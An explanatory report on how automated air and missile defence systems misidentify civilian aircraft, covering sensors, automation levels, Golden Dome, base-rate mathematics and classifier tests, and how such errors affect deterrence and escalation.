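# False alarms against civilian aircraft in automated missile defence, and their effects on deterrence and escalation

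## How an air defence system decides what an aircraft is

Air and missile defence is the work of detecting aircraft, drones and missiles and shooting down those that threaten a ship, a base or a country. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of at least 89 militaries that use systems built for this work. Airliners fly through the same sky, so each system and its crew must also work out which aircraft to leave alone. A false positive is a civilian or friendly aircraft that the system or its crew classes as hostile. A missed threat is a real attack that they class as harmless or do not detect. False positives have killed hundreds of airline passengers since the 1980s, and one during a crisis between armed states might also start fighting that neither side had planned.

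A warship in a narrow strait might detect an aircraft leaving an airfield that airliners and fighters share. The aircraft heads for the ship at 450 knots, or about 14 kilometres a minute, and its pilot does not answer the ship's radio calls. The crew cannot identify the aircraft from this silence, because an airline pilot might not be listening on that frequency and an attacker would not reply. If the crew waits, it will learn more about the aircraft's course and height, but a hostile fighter would come close enough to launch a missile. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes had about four minutes for a decision like this before it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board.

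### From radar echo to launch

An air defence system first has to detect the aircraft. A radar sends out pulses, and its processor compares the returning signals with the background echoes from waves, hills, rain and birds. The software reports an echo if it is strong enough to stand out from that background. An operator can change the sensitivity or blank out a sector that produces too much clutter. Whatever the settings, the curve of the earth limits how far away the radar can detect low-flying objects. A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile would arrive about a minute and a half later.

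Software next links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. It predicts where the object should be at the next sweep, looks for an echo near there and corrects its estimate. Operators remove duplicates and drop tracks that turn out to be clutter. Errors at this step are easy to overlook. When two aircraft cross, the software may attach each one's echo to the other's track. If two ships track the same aircraft under different numbers, their computers keep one number and may later assign the other to a different aircraft. A sailor who looks up the old number then gets the wrong aircraft's altitude.

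Identification and classification come next, and people often confuse them. Identifying a track means deciding whose it is: friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. Classifying it means deciding what it is: an airliner, a fighter, a drone or a missile. A classifier, which is a set of rules or a trained model that assigns tracks to these classes, can do part of the classification. The Aegis combat system on US cruisers in the 1980s could not determine aircraft types, so the crew had to. Even if the identification and classification are both correct, the pilot's intent may still be unclear. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes the drones that flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and nobody there had the authority to act.

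If there are several hostile tracks, the software ranks them by how soon each could reach what the system is defending, how close each will pass, and priorities that people programmed beforehand. The software does not check the label when it ranks them, so an airliner marked hostile will be near the top of the list if its route crosses the defended ship, because it is close and getting closer. Operators can reorder the list, and they check it against their rules of engagement, the orders that set when a unit may open fire.

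Weapon assignment depends mostly on geometry. The software calculates which launcher can reach the target, where the interceptor would meet it and how long an intercept will remain possible, and an operator accepts the pairing or picks another. An operator or the system itself then fires the interceptor. After launch, the radar guides the interceptor or hands over to the interceptor's own seeker, and the crew watches whether they need to fire again. Officers use the name "battle management system" for the software and staff that combine the sensor data, identify contacts, rank threats and assign weapons.

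### What the evidence can show about identity

The best single clue to an aircraft's identity is its coded reply to a radio query, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A transmitter beside the radar sends the query on one frequency, and a transponder, a radio set in the aircraft, answers with a code on another. Some codes are for military use only, and the newest Western one uses encryption, so an aircraft without the right key cannot produce a valid answer. Civil and military aircraft share other codes. The most familiar is four digits from 0 to 7, which an air traffic controller assigns to the flight. The aircraft usually reports its altitude as well.

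A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but failure to reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a broken transponder or an expired key can also cause it. A civil code does not prove that an aircraft is civilian, since military aircraft can send one too. If two aircraft lie in roughly the same direction and the operator has set the query for the wrong distance, the reply on the screen may come from the wrong aircraft.

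Most airliners also broadcast their identity, height, speed and satellite-navigation position about twice a second, without a signal to prompt them. Anyone with a receiver can pick up these messages, known as ADS-B. An air defence crew that has them on its display can often read the flight number. But the messages carry no encryption or proof of origin, so a forger can imitate them, and jamming of satellite navigation, which is common near wars, corrupts the position. Some military crews have no ADS-B receiver connected to their displays.

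Flight plans and air corridors can help identify an aircraft. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, recommends checking whether a track began at a known threat location and whether it keeps to a published corridor. Where airliners and fighters share a runway, the first check makes every departing airliner look like a threat. The second helps only if the air defence crew has the corridor on its map, and an attacker who knows the corridor can fly along it. Flights that leave late also no longer match the timetable.

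Movement clearly distinguishes a ballistic missile from an airliner, because the missile can descend from space at several kilometres a second. It is much less useful at ordinary aircraft speeds, since an airliner, a cruising fighter and a subsonic cruise missile can all fly at 450 knots. A steady climb suggests a departing airliner and a dive suggests an attack, but radars measure height less precisely than distance, and a hurried operator can misread whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

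The radar echo carries some information about the aircraft. Large aircraft tend to return more energy than small ones, and turning engine blades produce a pattern that can reveal the type of engine. But the strength of an echo can change many times over as an aircraft turns, and the blade pattern appears only when the radar has a view into the engine's intake or exhaust. Cameras identify aircraft better than radar does at short range in clear air. Bode and Watts quote a speaker in a promotional text for the Crotale, a short-range missile system from the French company Thales, who says that radar can show only whether an object is following its flight plan, while the infrared camera can tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone.

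A crew that collects five of these clues has fewer than five independent pieces of evidence, because one error can produce several of them. A wrong altitude, for example, can make an aircraft appear both to be diving and to have left its corridor.

### Fixed rules and trained models

The older way to combine the clues is to write rules. The Cove's article describes the "operating parameters" that govern a system's radar and weapons. Staff derive them from the rules of engagement, the criteria for calling a target hostile and the available identification data. A very simple rule might mark a track hostile if it gives no valid IFF reply, flies outside every corridor and approaches faster than 350 knots. Anyone can read such a rule and work out beforehand how it would classify a given aircraft. But the rule also applies unchanged in situations its author didn't foresee, such as an airliner with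 a dead transponder detouring around a thunderstorm.

A trained model learns from examples instead of following such a list. Engineers give it many tracks whose true class they know, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match. For a new track it then returns a score, say 0.8 for "hostile". Somebody still has to choose the decision threshold, which is the score at which the system calls a track hostile. (Written rules have a threshold too, which in the example above is implicit in the 350 knots.) A model can use combinations of clues that no rule-writer thought of, but it depends on its examples, and for missile defence these may be scarce. *The AI Challenge*, a Forecast International analysis of how AI might recognise missile launches from space, notes that the relevant data are largely classified, if they exist in the right kinds and amounts at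 all. It calls computer-generated substitutes a gamble, because models trained on them tend to fail in conditions that the generator left out. It proposes using trained models as modules in a larger system that does not rely on their outputs alone. For aircraft, there are recordings of millions of airline flights but of rather few real attacks.

Officials tend to call both methods "AI". In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that AI of some sort had been in American weapon systems for 15 to 20 years, which would include a lot of software that nobody would now call a trained model. A purchasing notice of September 2026 shows more clearly what the Pentagon wants next. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that merges video,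 satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into warnings with confidence scores. Existing tools, according to the notice, "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". The new software must display a result within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The only accuracy requirement in the published description is "significant" improvement over current systems. The scores may go to an analyst, to a supervisor or straight into automated command software, so the same score of 0.8 might lead to a second look in one unit and a launch in another.

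### Approval, veto and automatic fire

The consequences of a wrong label depend on what has to happen between the label and the launch. Bode and Watts, who study international relations, adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the software does | What the operator does | Common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Supplies information | Deliberates about a specific target, then attacks | In the loop |
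| b | Suggests a list of targets | Chooses from the list | In the loop |
| c | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | On the loop |
| d | Selects a target and attacks unless stopped | Has a limited time to veto | On the loop |
| e | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing | Out of the loop |

Crews use a simpler scheme with three modes, described in The Cove's article. In manual mode, the operator assesses the threat and works the system. In semi-automatic mode, the software produces a firing solution and the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the software fires at whatever meets the operating parameters, and the operator can only intervene to stop it. Commanders can mix the modes, such as by using semi-automatic against aircraft in a crowded sky and automatic against cruise missiles that give little warning.

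If the operator does nothing, a launch that needs approval is stopped, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead. Bode and Watts argue that this difference can vanish under time pressure, because an operator with a few seconds and no separate source of information approves what the machine proposes, and the launch goes ahead just as it would if nobody used a veto. This is plausible for missiles that appear over the horizon 90 seconds away, but harder to apply to an aircraft that a crew has watched for several minutes. The Cove article, by contrast, suggests that automatic mode might have recognised the Iranian airliner in 1988 as harmless. It offers no test of that claim, which is hard to reconcile with Aegis's inability to tell one type of aircraft from another.

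The consequences of an error matter here as much as the available time. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that Israel's Home Front Command lets a radar detection trigger public warnings without human involvement, under rules that people wrote beforehand and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. A false warning sends people to shelters unnecessarily, but hitting an airliner with an interceptor is irreversible.

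The fullest public survey of fielded systems is Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, guns or short-range missiles that form the last line of defence for a ship or base. Eleven more defend a wider area, among them the American Patriot, the Russian S-400 and Israel's Iron Dome. The other six are designed to intercept ballistic missiles. Automatic fire is decades old. The American Phalanx gun entered service in 1980 and its Soviet counterpart, the AK-630M, in 1979, and sources describe the modernised versions as fully automatic in tracking and targeting. Several close-in systems, including the Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper, reportedly need about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. The S-400 needs nine or ten seconds, and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. One source in the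 catalogue describes the Patriot as nearly autonomous except for the final launch decision. Designers of India's ballistic missile defence have said that it may need a human only to abort an interception.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over some of these decisions has become "meaningless", and they want a treaty to restore it. Their figures partly support that conclusion. Six seconds is too short for deliberation, but that figure describes what a machine can do in one mode. The catalogue cannot show how often crews choose that mode, because armies keep their rules of engagement secret. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise every release of weapons from Phalanx, although the system can fire by itself. Many entries rest on manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts themselves advise reading the catalogue as indicative. It dates from early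 2021, before the newest American programmes took shape.

### The Integrated Battle Command System and Golden Dome

Air defence units have traditionally consisted of a radar, a command post and launchers that work with one another but not with neighbouring units. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which Northrop Grumman builds, fuses data from many sensors into one picture and lets the best-placed launcher use it. Eurasia Review's *Northrop Grumman Selected To Build New Variant*, an October 2026 article that relies on the company's account, reports that IBCS is in full-rate production, operational in Poland and fielded for American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The Army has ordered two prototypes of a new version, a van with six operator workstations and four staff stations, for delivery by June 2027. Northrop Grumman lists "automation to advance decision-making"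 among the new technologies but does not specify which decisions. Pooling radars ought to help identification, because a second radar detects the aircraft from another angle and may correct the first, but the network would also send a wrong identification to every crew at once.

Golden Dome applies this idea to a whole country. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 to shield the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with sensors and perhaps interceptors in orbit. Its director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, puts the cost at $185 billion; the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, a first operational capability was due in the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035, with Congress still divided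 over funding for 2027. Guetlein has said that the first stage should protect against a "decapitation" strike on the national leadership or an attack by a rogue state. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* infers that this stage could amount to the existing interceptors in Alaska with some changes, plus batteries of Patriot and THAAD, a longer-range Army system against ballistic missiles.

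Pentagon slides from August 2025 announced an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" and named IBCS as a component to connect, but Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) found no serving official who would explain the phrase. At a nearby conference, Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, spoke of moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cutting a team of a dozen to two. A year later Guetlein was more specific, saying that AI would mainly combine data from military, commercial, civil and some allied sensors, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). He said the system would then also need AI to choose a weapon for each threat, carry out the engagement and assess the damage. Operators would select the degree of automation, "from none to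 fully automated". Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, has called for an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

In September Guetlein added that control in peacetime could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with more automation as the threat accelerates. The phrase "in the loop" covers an operator who studies each target and, in much official usage, one who only approves the software's choice. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who strongly support the programme, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what the system should do with a track that looks like a launch but could be debris. They searched the contract awards for a rule connecting sensor to weapon, or a test of such a rule, and found neither.

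Golden Dome's organisation is also unsettled. Colonel Kevin Stonerook, deputy commander of the task force preparing it for use, said in October that "there's a lot we still have to figure out", according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). The roles of the three main operations centres were among the open questions, and planners were to discuss them at a meeting late that month. ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* places two of the centres in Colorado and one in Florida.

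The Golden Dome programme has tested its command software at least twice, in December 2025 and the summer of 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the tests were meant to validate the software and the links between sensors and weapons over very long distances. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command software "passed with flying colors". Officials have released few details, and their public accounts do not mention how well the software distinguished civil aircraft from threats. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* reports that Guetlein withholds the architecture to avoid giving adversaries a head start. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the identification chain of a system that will operate over some of the busiest airspace in the world.

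### Deterrence, crisis stability and escalation

Guetlein says the first stage is meant to "deter" an attack. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that an attack would not be worthwhile. The opponent may expect painful retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or expect the attack to fail (deterrence by denial). Missile defence works by denial, though strategists disagree about whether a national system strengthens or weakens deterrence between nuclear powers.

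Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems near. It weakens when a government believes it will lose any forces it does not use immediately. Even a false belief has this effect, so crisis stability depends partly on warning systems and how they label objects in the sky.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Accidental escalation begins with an act nobody intended, such as a mistaken launch. Inadvertent escalation begins with an intended act that affects the other side in a way the attacker did not foresee. An example is bombing a radar to protect one's own aircraft when the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack. Shooting down an airliner counts as accidental because the crew of the ship or missile battery, although it usually fires on purpose, does not mean to attack an airliner.

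## The mathematics of rare threats: why fewer misses mean more false alarms

An air defence crew can mistakenly fire at an airliner or let an attacker through. Changing the decision threshold to make one of these mistakes rarer makes the other more common. Engineers worked out the mathematics of this trade-off for electronic signals in the 1950s and called it signal detection theory. Psychologists and doctors later applied it to other yes-or-no judgements. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to cancer scans, cracked aircraft wings and violent patients, and its opening examples include judging whether a plane intends to attack a ship.

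### One track and two distributions

Suppose the software gives each track a higher score the more it resembles an attack. Civil aircraft mostly score low and hostile tracks mostly score high, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold can separate them completely. For example, an airliner with a dead transponder may score higher than a cruise missile flying along an airway.

For any threshold, each track has one of four outcomes. A hostile track is a detection if it scores above the threshold and a missed threat if it doesn't. A civil track is a false positive if it scores above the threshold, and otherwise the system correctly leaves it alone. The same arithmetic applies to friendly military aircraft, which the crew also wants to leave alone.

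If the crew lowers the threshold, more hostile and civil tracks score above it, so the detection rate (the share of hostile tracks that the system flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of civil tracks that it flags) both rise. The table below is illustrative and assumes that both score distributions are bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a threshold that flags 95% of hostile tracks also flags one civil track in 10,000.

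| Threats detected | Civil tracks flagged as hostile | False positives per 5,000 civil tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 45,000 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1 in 840 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 87 | 57 |

Cutting misses from 5% to 1% multiplies false positives by twelve, and cutting misses further to 0.1% multiplies false positives by nearly ten again. These figures depend on the assumption that scores follow bell curves. Real results may well be worse, because the airliners with the highest scores are unusual ones, such as those that are lost, damaged or tuned to the wrong radio frequency. Better evidence, such as data from a sharper radar, moves the two distributions apart and can reduce both misses and false positives.

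Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but no limit on false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. A manufacturer can meet such a specification by lowering the threshold, without improving the sensor.

### The rule for the best threshold

The best threshold depends on how common threats are and how bad each mistake would be. The base rate is the share of all tracks that really are hostile. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this evidence from a hostile aircraft divided by the probability of getting it from a civil one. If a fast, silent approach is 30 times as common among attackers as among airliners, its likelihood ratio is 30. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, a crew should call a track hostile when:

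likelihood ratio > (P(civil) / P(hostile)) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a missed threat)

Here P(hostile) is the base rate and P(civil) is the share of tracks that are civil. The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If the crew calls the track hostile, the expected loss is the probability that it is civil, given the evidence, times the loss from a false positive. If the crew calls it civil, the expected loss is the probability that it is hostile, given the evidence, times the loss from a missed threat. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a track is hostile given the evidence are the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting these odds into the comparison gives the rule. Swets and colleagues credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 in a form that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

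If there is one hostile track for every 50,000 civil ones and a missed threat is as bad as a false alarm, a commander should act only when the evidence is more than 50,000 times as likely to appear if the track is hostile as if it is civil. For a commander who thinks a missed threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 5,000.

At the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, Ralston worked this out for air defence in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999). He invented error rates for four sources: IFF, a radar that recognises aircraft types, a human observer and a data network. He ranked the 54 possible combinations of their readings by likelihood ratio, which depends only on how well the sensors perform. He then used the rule to decide where in the ranking "hostile" should begin, a cut-off that depends only on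 the base rate and the costs.

When 90% of aircraft were friendly, Ralston's cut-off was a likelihood ratio of 81. The system then declared only 13% of enemy aircraft hostile, along with 0.06% of friendly ones. Most of the other enemy aircraft were classed as "unknown, assume enemy", an intermediate category that would not normally lead to an attack. When 99% were friendly, which Ralston thought possible after several days of a successful air campaign, the best rule was never to declare anything hostile, because even the most incriminating combination, with all four sources pointing to an enemy, had a likelihood ratio of 270, well below the new cut-off of 891. The sensors were mediocre by design, so the result provides little evidence about any real system. But it does show that sensors good enough at one base rate can be useless for firing decisions at another.

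Intermediate categories ease the trade-off because a crew can set a low threshold for taking a closer look and a much higher one for firing. This helps only if there is time for the closer look. Ralston also tried allowing a declaration only where he could keep both error rates below 1%, but the system then left a large fraction of aircraft unidentified.

Some fielded systems already use this mathematics. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a standard military method built into several naval and ground-based air defence systems. Staff enter the expected mix of friendly, neutral and enemy aircraft, which serves as the base rate, and a table of losses for each wrong label. The software multiplies the evidence from its sources, combines the result with the base rate and proposes the label with the lowest expected loss. It can also warn the operator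 when the evidence strongly supports a label that the base rate makes very unlikely. When the alert state changes from peace to tension, the system switches to another loss table. An airliner could then go from "neutral" to "suspect" without any change in its flight or in the radar data.

### The same alert in peace and in war

An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. A system detects 95% of threats and flags one civil track in 10,000 as hostile. In peacetime it handles 5,000 civil tracks a day and meets one real threat every ten days. In war it handles only 500 civil tracks a day, because most airlines stay away, and meets 20 real threats a day.

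| | Peacetime | War |
|---|---|---|
| Civil tracks per day | 5,000 | 500 |
| Real threats per day | 0.1 | 20 |
| False alerts per day | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| True alerts per day | 0.095 | 19 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | 99.7% |

The sensors, software and threshold are the same in both columns. In peacetime, about five in six alerts are false. In war, nearly all alerts are real, but the system still flags an airliner about every 20 days.

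The peacetime figure surprises most people, who tend to take "one error in 10,000" to mean "almost certainly right". Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers software that detects break-ins to computers, assuming a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. He calculates that even if the software detected every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% makes little difference to the share of alarms that are real.

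The same is true of the peacetime air defence system. If engineers raised its detection rate from 95% to 100%, the share of alerts that are real would rise from 16% to 17%. A tenfold cut in false positives would raise it to 66%. Swets and colleagues cite a more extreme estimate, for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered in the 1980s. The detector would have caught 95% of bombs and flagged 5% of harmless bags, which in normal use meant about five million false alarms for each real bomb.

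A real war can have a lower base rate of threats than the invented war in the example. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board rounded this to 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, which is closer to the example's peacetime than to its war. Patriots also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents. That is about one in 20,000 sorties, but two of the eleven engagements that the Board's summary describes. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the army had sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have justified more automation than the conditions they actually faced.

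The Iraqi figures also show that an error rate means little until somebody says what it counts. About 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft, so the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Measured per observation, the error rate was tiny. A test that reports one error in a million radar looks may therefore describe a system that misidentifies one flight in several thousand, if it looks at each flight many times. (How many trials it takes to establish such a low rate at all is a separate problem for those who test classifiers.)

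In the hypothetical peacetime, a crew gets a false alert every other day and soon learns to check each one. In the hypothetical war, a crew gets about 380 correct alerts for each false one, so it has good reason to believe the next. Suppose the peacetime crew fires without checking on one alert in 1,000, and the wartime crew on nine in ten. The peacetime system produces about 180 false alerts a year and the wartime system about 18, but the peacetime crew would fire on an airliner about once in five years and the wartime crew about 16 times a year. Crews are therefore more likely to act on a false alert when alerts are usually right, because they check fewer of them. The wartime crew's trust is reasonable, since 99.7% of its alerts are right and a delay could lead to deaths. How far real operators adjust their trust to a system's record is a question for experiments.

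A fixed threshold also implies different judgements in peace and in war about how bad each error is. On the bell-curve assumption, a track exactly at the example's threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 260. In peacetime this setting would suit only a commander who thought a missed threat about 190 times as bad as a false positive. In war it would suit one who thought a false positive about ten times as bad as a missed threat. Hardly anyone holds both views, so the threshold should change when war begins. If both errors were equally bad, a crew following the rule would lower the threshold until misses fell from one a day to about one every three days. The system would then flag an airliner every four days instead of every 20. A crew that follows the rule perfectly will therefore put the remaining airliners at more risk as attacks become more common.

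Swets and colleagues found the opposite failure in blood tests for HIV. Manufacturers had chosen the thresholds for screening donated blood, and left them unchanged when clinics began to use the tests on groups in which between 30 and 45,000 people per 100,000 were infected. If the consequences of each kind of error were the same in every group, the best threshold would have ranged from a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 in the group with the fewest infections to nearly 1 in the group with the most.

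### What a second sensor adds

A crew can improve its evidence by adding a second sensor, even one that is not very good. Suppose the invented system gets an infrared camera that recognises 95% of threats but also mistakes one airliner in 100 for a threat, a hundred times the original system's rate. If the two sensors err independently and an alert requires both to detect a threat, the false-positive rate falls to one in a million. In peacetime the system now flags an airliner every 200 days, and the share of alerts that are real rises from 16% to 95%. But it misses about 10% of threats instead of 5%, because a miss by either sensor now prevents an alert. If the crew instead accepts an alert from either sensor, misses fall to 0.25%, but the system flags about 50 airliners a day.

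Ralston found a similar gain when he added three more hypothetical sources of information to his four: whether the aircraft kept to the airspace rules, where it had taken off, and whether it had done anything hostile. With the threshold set to catch half of the hostile aircraft, the share of friendly ones declared hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%, even though none of the three added sources was especially accurate. He stressed that the result depended on the sources being independent.

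Real sensors often share causes of error. Jamming can corrupt an airliner's broadcast position and hide its transponder reply at the same time. Two systems using the same outdated flight-plan database will both report that a delayed flight has no plan. A radar misaligned by a degree or two may place an airliner outside its corridor and attach the airliner's IFF reply to another track. The next table shows how such a shared cause affects the peacetime system when both sensors must agree.

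| Share of the original system's false positives that the camera repeats for a shared reason | Airliner flagged every | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 days | 95% |
| 10% | 18 days | 62% |
| 50% | 4 days | 26% |
| All | 2 days | 15% |

In the last row, the second sensor makes the results slightly worse because it removes no false positives and still blocks some correct alerts. Adding more sensors with the same weakness would not help, because the false-positive rate cannot fall below the rate produced by the shared cause.

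Software that treats dependent sources as independent will also be overconfident. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice doubles its weight and distorts the final probability. In Ralston's air defence example, a ground observer's eyesight does not depend on an aircraft's transponder, so the two are close to independent, but an identity received over a data network may come from someone else's earlier IFF query. A crew that queries the same broken transponder again learns almost nothing new.

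In principle the software can correct for this. The 2009 edition of NATO's standard *Identification Data Combining Process* has a chapter on combining sources that depend on one another. But according to *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), earlier methods for combining correlated decisions need some prior knowledge of how the sensors' outputs vary together. For air defence, engineers would have to know how often two sensors mistake the same airliner for a threat, and there are few such events to learn from. Ralston left partial correlation out of his calculations and listed it among the topics for further research.

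### Costs, base rates and imitation

The rule requires a value for the harm each type of error would do, and engineers can't measure this. They can't calculate, for example, how many airline passengers' lives a navy should risk to protect a ship's crew. Ralston expected commanders to base their estimates on such things as the enemy's weapons, the vulnerability of the targets and the political consequences of friendly fire, and thought some subjective judgement would always remain. The people who set the threshold also tend to belong to the side that a missed threat would kill, while the passengers may be foreigners. The values can also change overnight, and governments have loosened rules of engagement after a missed attack. In a crisis, the harm from a false positive includes the chance that the other side retaliates, to which nobody can assign a value.

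Officials rarely state such costs in public. Swets and colleagues note that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital should detain to prevent the release of one violent patient. They answer that any threshold implies a view of the costs, and that writing this view down at least allows others to criticise it. This seems right for air defence too, although a government that published its figures would also tell an attacker how suspicious an aircraft can look before anyone fires.

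Base rates are hardest to know in a crisis. In peacetime and in a long war, staff can count recent attacks, but a crisis between two armed states may have no close precedent. Suppose 2,000 civil tracks a day still cross the area, and intelligence officers disagree about whether to expect one attack a day or one in 100 days. With the detection and false-positive rates from the original example, an alert is 83% likely to be real on the first estimate and 5% likely on the second. The evidence about the aircraft is the same in both cases, so the decision to fire would depend almost entirely on a guess about the other government's intentions.

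A single probability on a display doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A figure of 50% may come from strong evidence on both sides or from hardly any evidence at all. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that evidence of identity is often sparse, so automated estimates should show the operator ignorance and ambiguity as well as uncertainty. A crew could then see when to look for more evidence, but would still lack the base rate.

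The calculations so far treat the scores of hostile aircraft as fixed, but an attacker can change them by flying and transmitting like an airliner. Suppose that this imitation halves the distance between the two bell curves. At the old threshold, the system would detect 15% of threats instead of 95%. To get back to 95%, the crew would have to accept a false-positive rate of 15%, or 750 airliners flagged as threats each day in the hypothetical peacetime example. Bodenmüller warns that ships' identity broadcasts, the maritime counterpart of ADS-B, are easy to falsify, and that false content can mislead the software that matches broadcasts to tracks.

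Axelsson notes that a patient intruder can gradually teach a self-learning detector that his activity is normal. An air force might do the same by flying a suspicious route every day for months. Axelsson also repeats old advice from the security trade to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. By setting off enough harmless alerts, an adversary could lower a crew's trust in the system before a real attack, or lead its commanders to raise the threshold.

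## Tests of machine classifiers

An air defence force can predict how many of its alerts will be false only if it knows how often its classifier flags civil aircraft and how often it misses attackers. Armed forces keep their systems' error rates secret, but university researchers publish tests of trained models, mostly on simulated aircraft or recordings of a few aircraft types. These tests show how such models fail and roughly how much their accuracy falls in difficult conditions.

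### Radar profiles, tracks and images

Much of the recent research uses high-resolution range profiles. A radar with enough bandwidth can separate the echoes from parts of an aircraft that lie at slightly different distances, such as the nose, the engines and the tail. These echoes form a row of peaks, called a range profile, and a neural network can learn which patterns of peaks match each type of aircraft. The pattern changes as the aircraft turns, and jamming (radio signals meant to blind or mislead a radar) can distort it or add false peaks.

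In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 5,661 measured radar profiles of five airliner types, with jamming added. Their network identified the correct type 97% of the time under jamming settings it had trained on. It did equally well on simulated profiles of six military types, including the F-16 and the B-2. But the two groups were in separate datasets, so the network never had to distinguish airliners from military aircraft.

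*JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a network on radar profiles with up to four kinds of jamming at once. The network correctly classified about 94% of profiles from 12 simulated aircraft types and about 96% from three measured types. Datasets with so few aircraft types are common. The measured data in *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025) also cover three: an Antonov transport, a Yak-42 airliner and a Cessna business jet.

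Other models classify aircraft by their movement. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) simulated 4,000 tracks, 500 for each of eight classes that included airliners, bombers, fighters and air-to-air missiles. Using speed, altitude, acceleration, turn rate and echo strength, three models scored between 74% and 81%. Combining their outputs and updating the result each second raised the score to 88%.

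| Test | Data | Classes | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Measured profiles | 5 airliner types | 97% | 89% (unfamiliar jamming settings) |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated profiles | 6 military types | 97% | 84% (unfamiliar jamming settings) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Simulated profiles | 12 aircraft types | 94% | 76% (heaviest noise and jamming) |
| Bhutia and colleagues | Simulated tracks | 8 classes | 88% | 73% (heaviest added noise) |

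These percentages measure overall accuracy, not the false-positive rate, so confusing two fighters counts as heavily as confusing an airliner with a bomber. Bhutia and colleagues' 88% is even less informative about false positives, because they let the system answer "bomber or airliner" and counted that as correct for either. They reasonably argue that an uncertain answer is safer for a pilot than a wrong one, but their score only partly measures how well the system tells bombers from airliners, which is the distinction an air defence crew most needs.

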